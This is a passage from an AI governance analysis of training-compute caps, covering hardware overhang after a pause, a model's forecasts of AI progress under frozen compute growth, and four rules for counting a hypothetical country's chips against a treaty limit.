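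AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For instance, American scientists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them the following year under strict new guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field when work in it stops. And if the restricted technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, that input may improve more slowly.

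The last of these reasons is weak if the cap applies only to training, because customers would still want inference and chip makers would still have a large market. A reader of AI Impacts made the related point that the bottleneck in AI may be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper with or without a pause. The historical search found only one case, the land speed record, in which an outside interruption led to faster growth. That is good evidence against assuming that a jump must follow, but AI under a training cap might well be another such case.

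Overhang is therefore a better argument against capping use alone than against caps in general. A cap on capacity that stopped the stock from growing would remove most of the hardware overhang, though better chip designs and algorithms could still accumulate. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests another remedy, raising the ceiling gradually. Suppose the ceiling equals the largest feasible run when a three-year pause begins, and computing power grows 2.5 times a year. By the end of the pause, developers could do a run almost 16 times larger. If the ceiling then rose fivefold each year while computing power kept growing at the same rate, the ceiling would catch up with the largest feasible run in about four years.

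Carlsmith also warns against imagining a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would prefer restrictions that continue at each new level of capability, with developers allowed to proceed once they meet the safety standard for the next level. This would prevent an orderly ending from causing a jump, but it would not help if a party walked out, which is when a large reserve would matter most.

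### What if computing power stopped growing?

The AI Futures Project's mathematical model of AI progress gives some idea of what a cap on capacity might achieve. In one reported run, the model predicts an "automated coder", an AI that could do all of an AI company's programming, in 2030. If the computing power for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. Superintelligence then takes well over five more years, compared with 16 months in the ordinary run.

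The delay is so long because researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models. The model assumes that ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. On a simplified calculation, roughly 70% of the growth in research effort comes from more computing power, and most of the rest from hiring more people. A cap that applied only to large training runs would still allow much of this growth, because developers could keep adding chips for small experiments.

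The result depends heavily on when the growth stops. If it stops at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year later than it otherwise would, because by 2029 developers already have more chips and less work left to do. If this is even roughly right, a cap on capacity would lose most of its effect after two more years of accumulation.

Neither date is very reliable. The run used one forecaster's parameters and an unreleased version of the model, and the assumed benefit of extra computing power came partly from interviews and surveys. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design of better hardware. The finding that an earlier freeze achieves much more than a later one is more believable than the dates. These runs don't show what would happen if growth resumed, so they can't settle the argument about overhang.

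### Four counting rules for one country

An example makes it easier to choose a counting rule. Country C is invented, and so are the times it would need to prepare each group of chips for a forbidden run.

| C's chips | Number | Days before they could join the run |
|---|---|---|
| Training permitted models | 10,000 | 0 |
| Running inference | 40,000 | 30 |
| Installed but without power | 20,000 | 120 |
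| In boxes | 30,000 | 180 |

If every chip is an H100 at 40% utilisation, C could perform 10^26 operations in 82 days. It could perform 10^27 in 379 days, compared with 603 if it had no unpowered or boxed chips. Now suppose C joins an agreement with a limit of 60,000 chips. There are four ways to count them:

- Exempt the reserve, so that only running chips count.
- Count every chip in full.
- Weight each chip by its readiness, using the share of a 360-day period for which it could take part in a forbidden run. A training chip counts as 1, an inference chip as 0.92, an unpowered chip as 0.67 and a boxed chip as 0.5.
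- Set separate ceilings, here 50,000 for running chips and 10,000 for the reserve.

The next table assumes that C complies by giving up its least ready chips first and keeps the rest as they are.

| Rule | C's count | Chips C gives up | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Days to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 50,000 | None | 82 | 379 |
| Count fully | 100,000 | 40,000 | 82 | 522 |
| Weight by readiness | 75,000 | 30,000 | 82 | 465 |
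| Separate ceilings | 50,000 running, 50,000 in reserve | 40,000 | 82 | 522 |

Exempting the reserve is the least effective rule against the larger run, and it would become less effective over time because C could legally buy another 200,000 chips and leave them in boxes. If C could install them all within the same 180 days, it would then need only 246 days for 10^27 operations.

Full counting is the simplest rule to enforce, since inspectors don't have to decide whether a chip is running or how quickly it could start. But it encourages C to use every chip it keeps. If C found power for its remaining 10,000 unpowered chips and used them for inference, its breakout time would fall from 82 days to 73 for the smaller run and from 522 to 507 for the larger one.

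Separate ceilings would prevent this, because C already runs as many chips as it is allowed to. But keeping 10,000 chips idle would cost C about $175 million a year in rent at $2 an hour, for an extra 9 to 15 days of warning. That is poor value unless the reserve is large compared with the working chips. Separate ceilings would suit a country that needs spares and does little inference, which doesn't describe most large owners of AI chips.

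Weighting by readiness follows the logic of breakout time most closely and lets C keep 10,000 more chips than full counting does. But the result depends on the period negotiators choose. Over 180 days instead of 360, an inference chip would count as 0.83, an unpowered chip as 0.33 and a boxed chip as zero. C's total would be 50,000, so it would not have to give up any chips and could buy as many boxed chips as it liked. The period would have to be at least as long as the warning time the parties want. Inspectors would also need to check the preparation times, which owners would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

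Full counting is probably the best of the four rules for a first agreement, because weights would add disputes over every warehouse and power line. But it would not protect against the smaller run. C's training and inference chips finish 10^26 operations on day 82, before any of the reserve is ready, so the time is the same under every rule in the table. To lengthen that time, negotiators would have to lower the limit enough to restrict the inference chips, or make those chips unable to train. Even if C gave up all its inference chips and its reserve, its 10,000 training chips would finish in 289 days.
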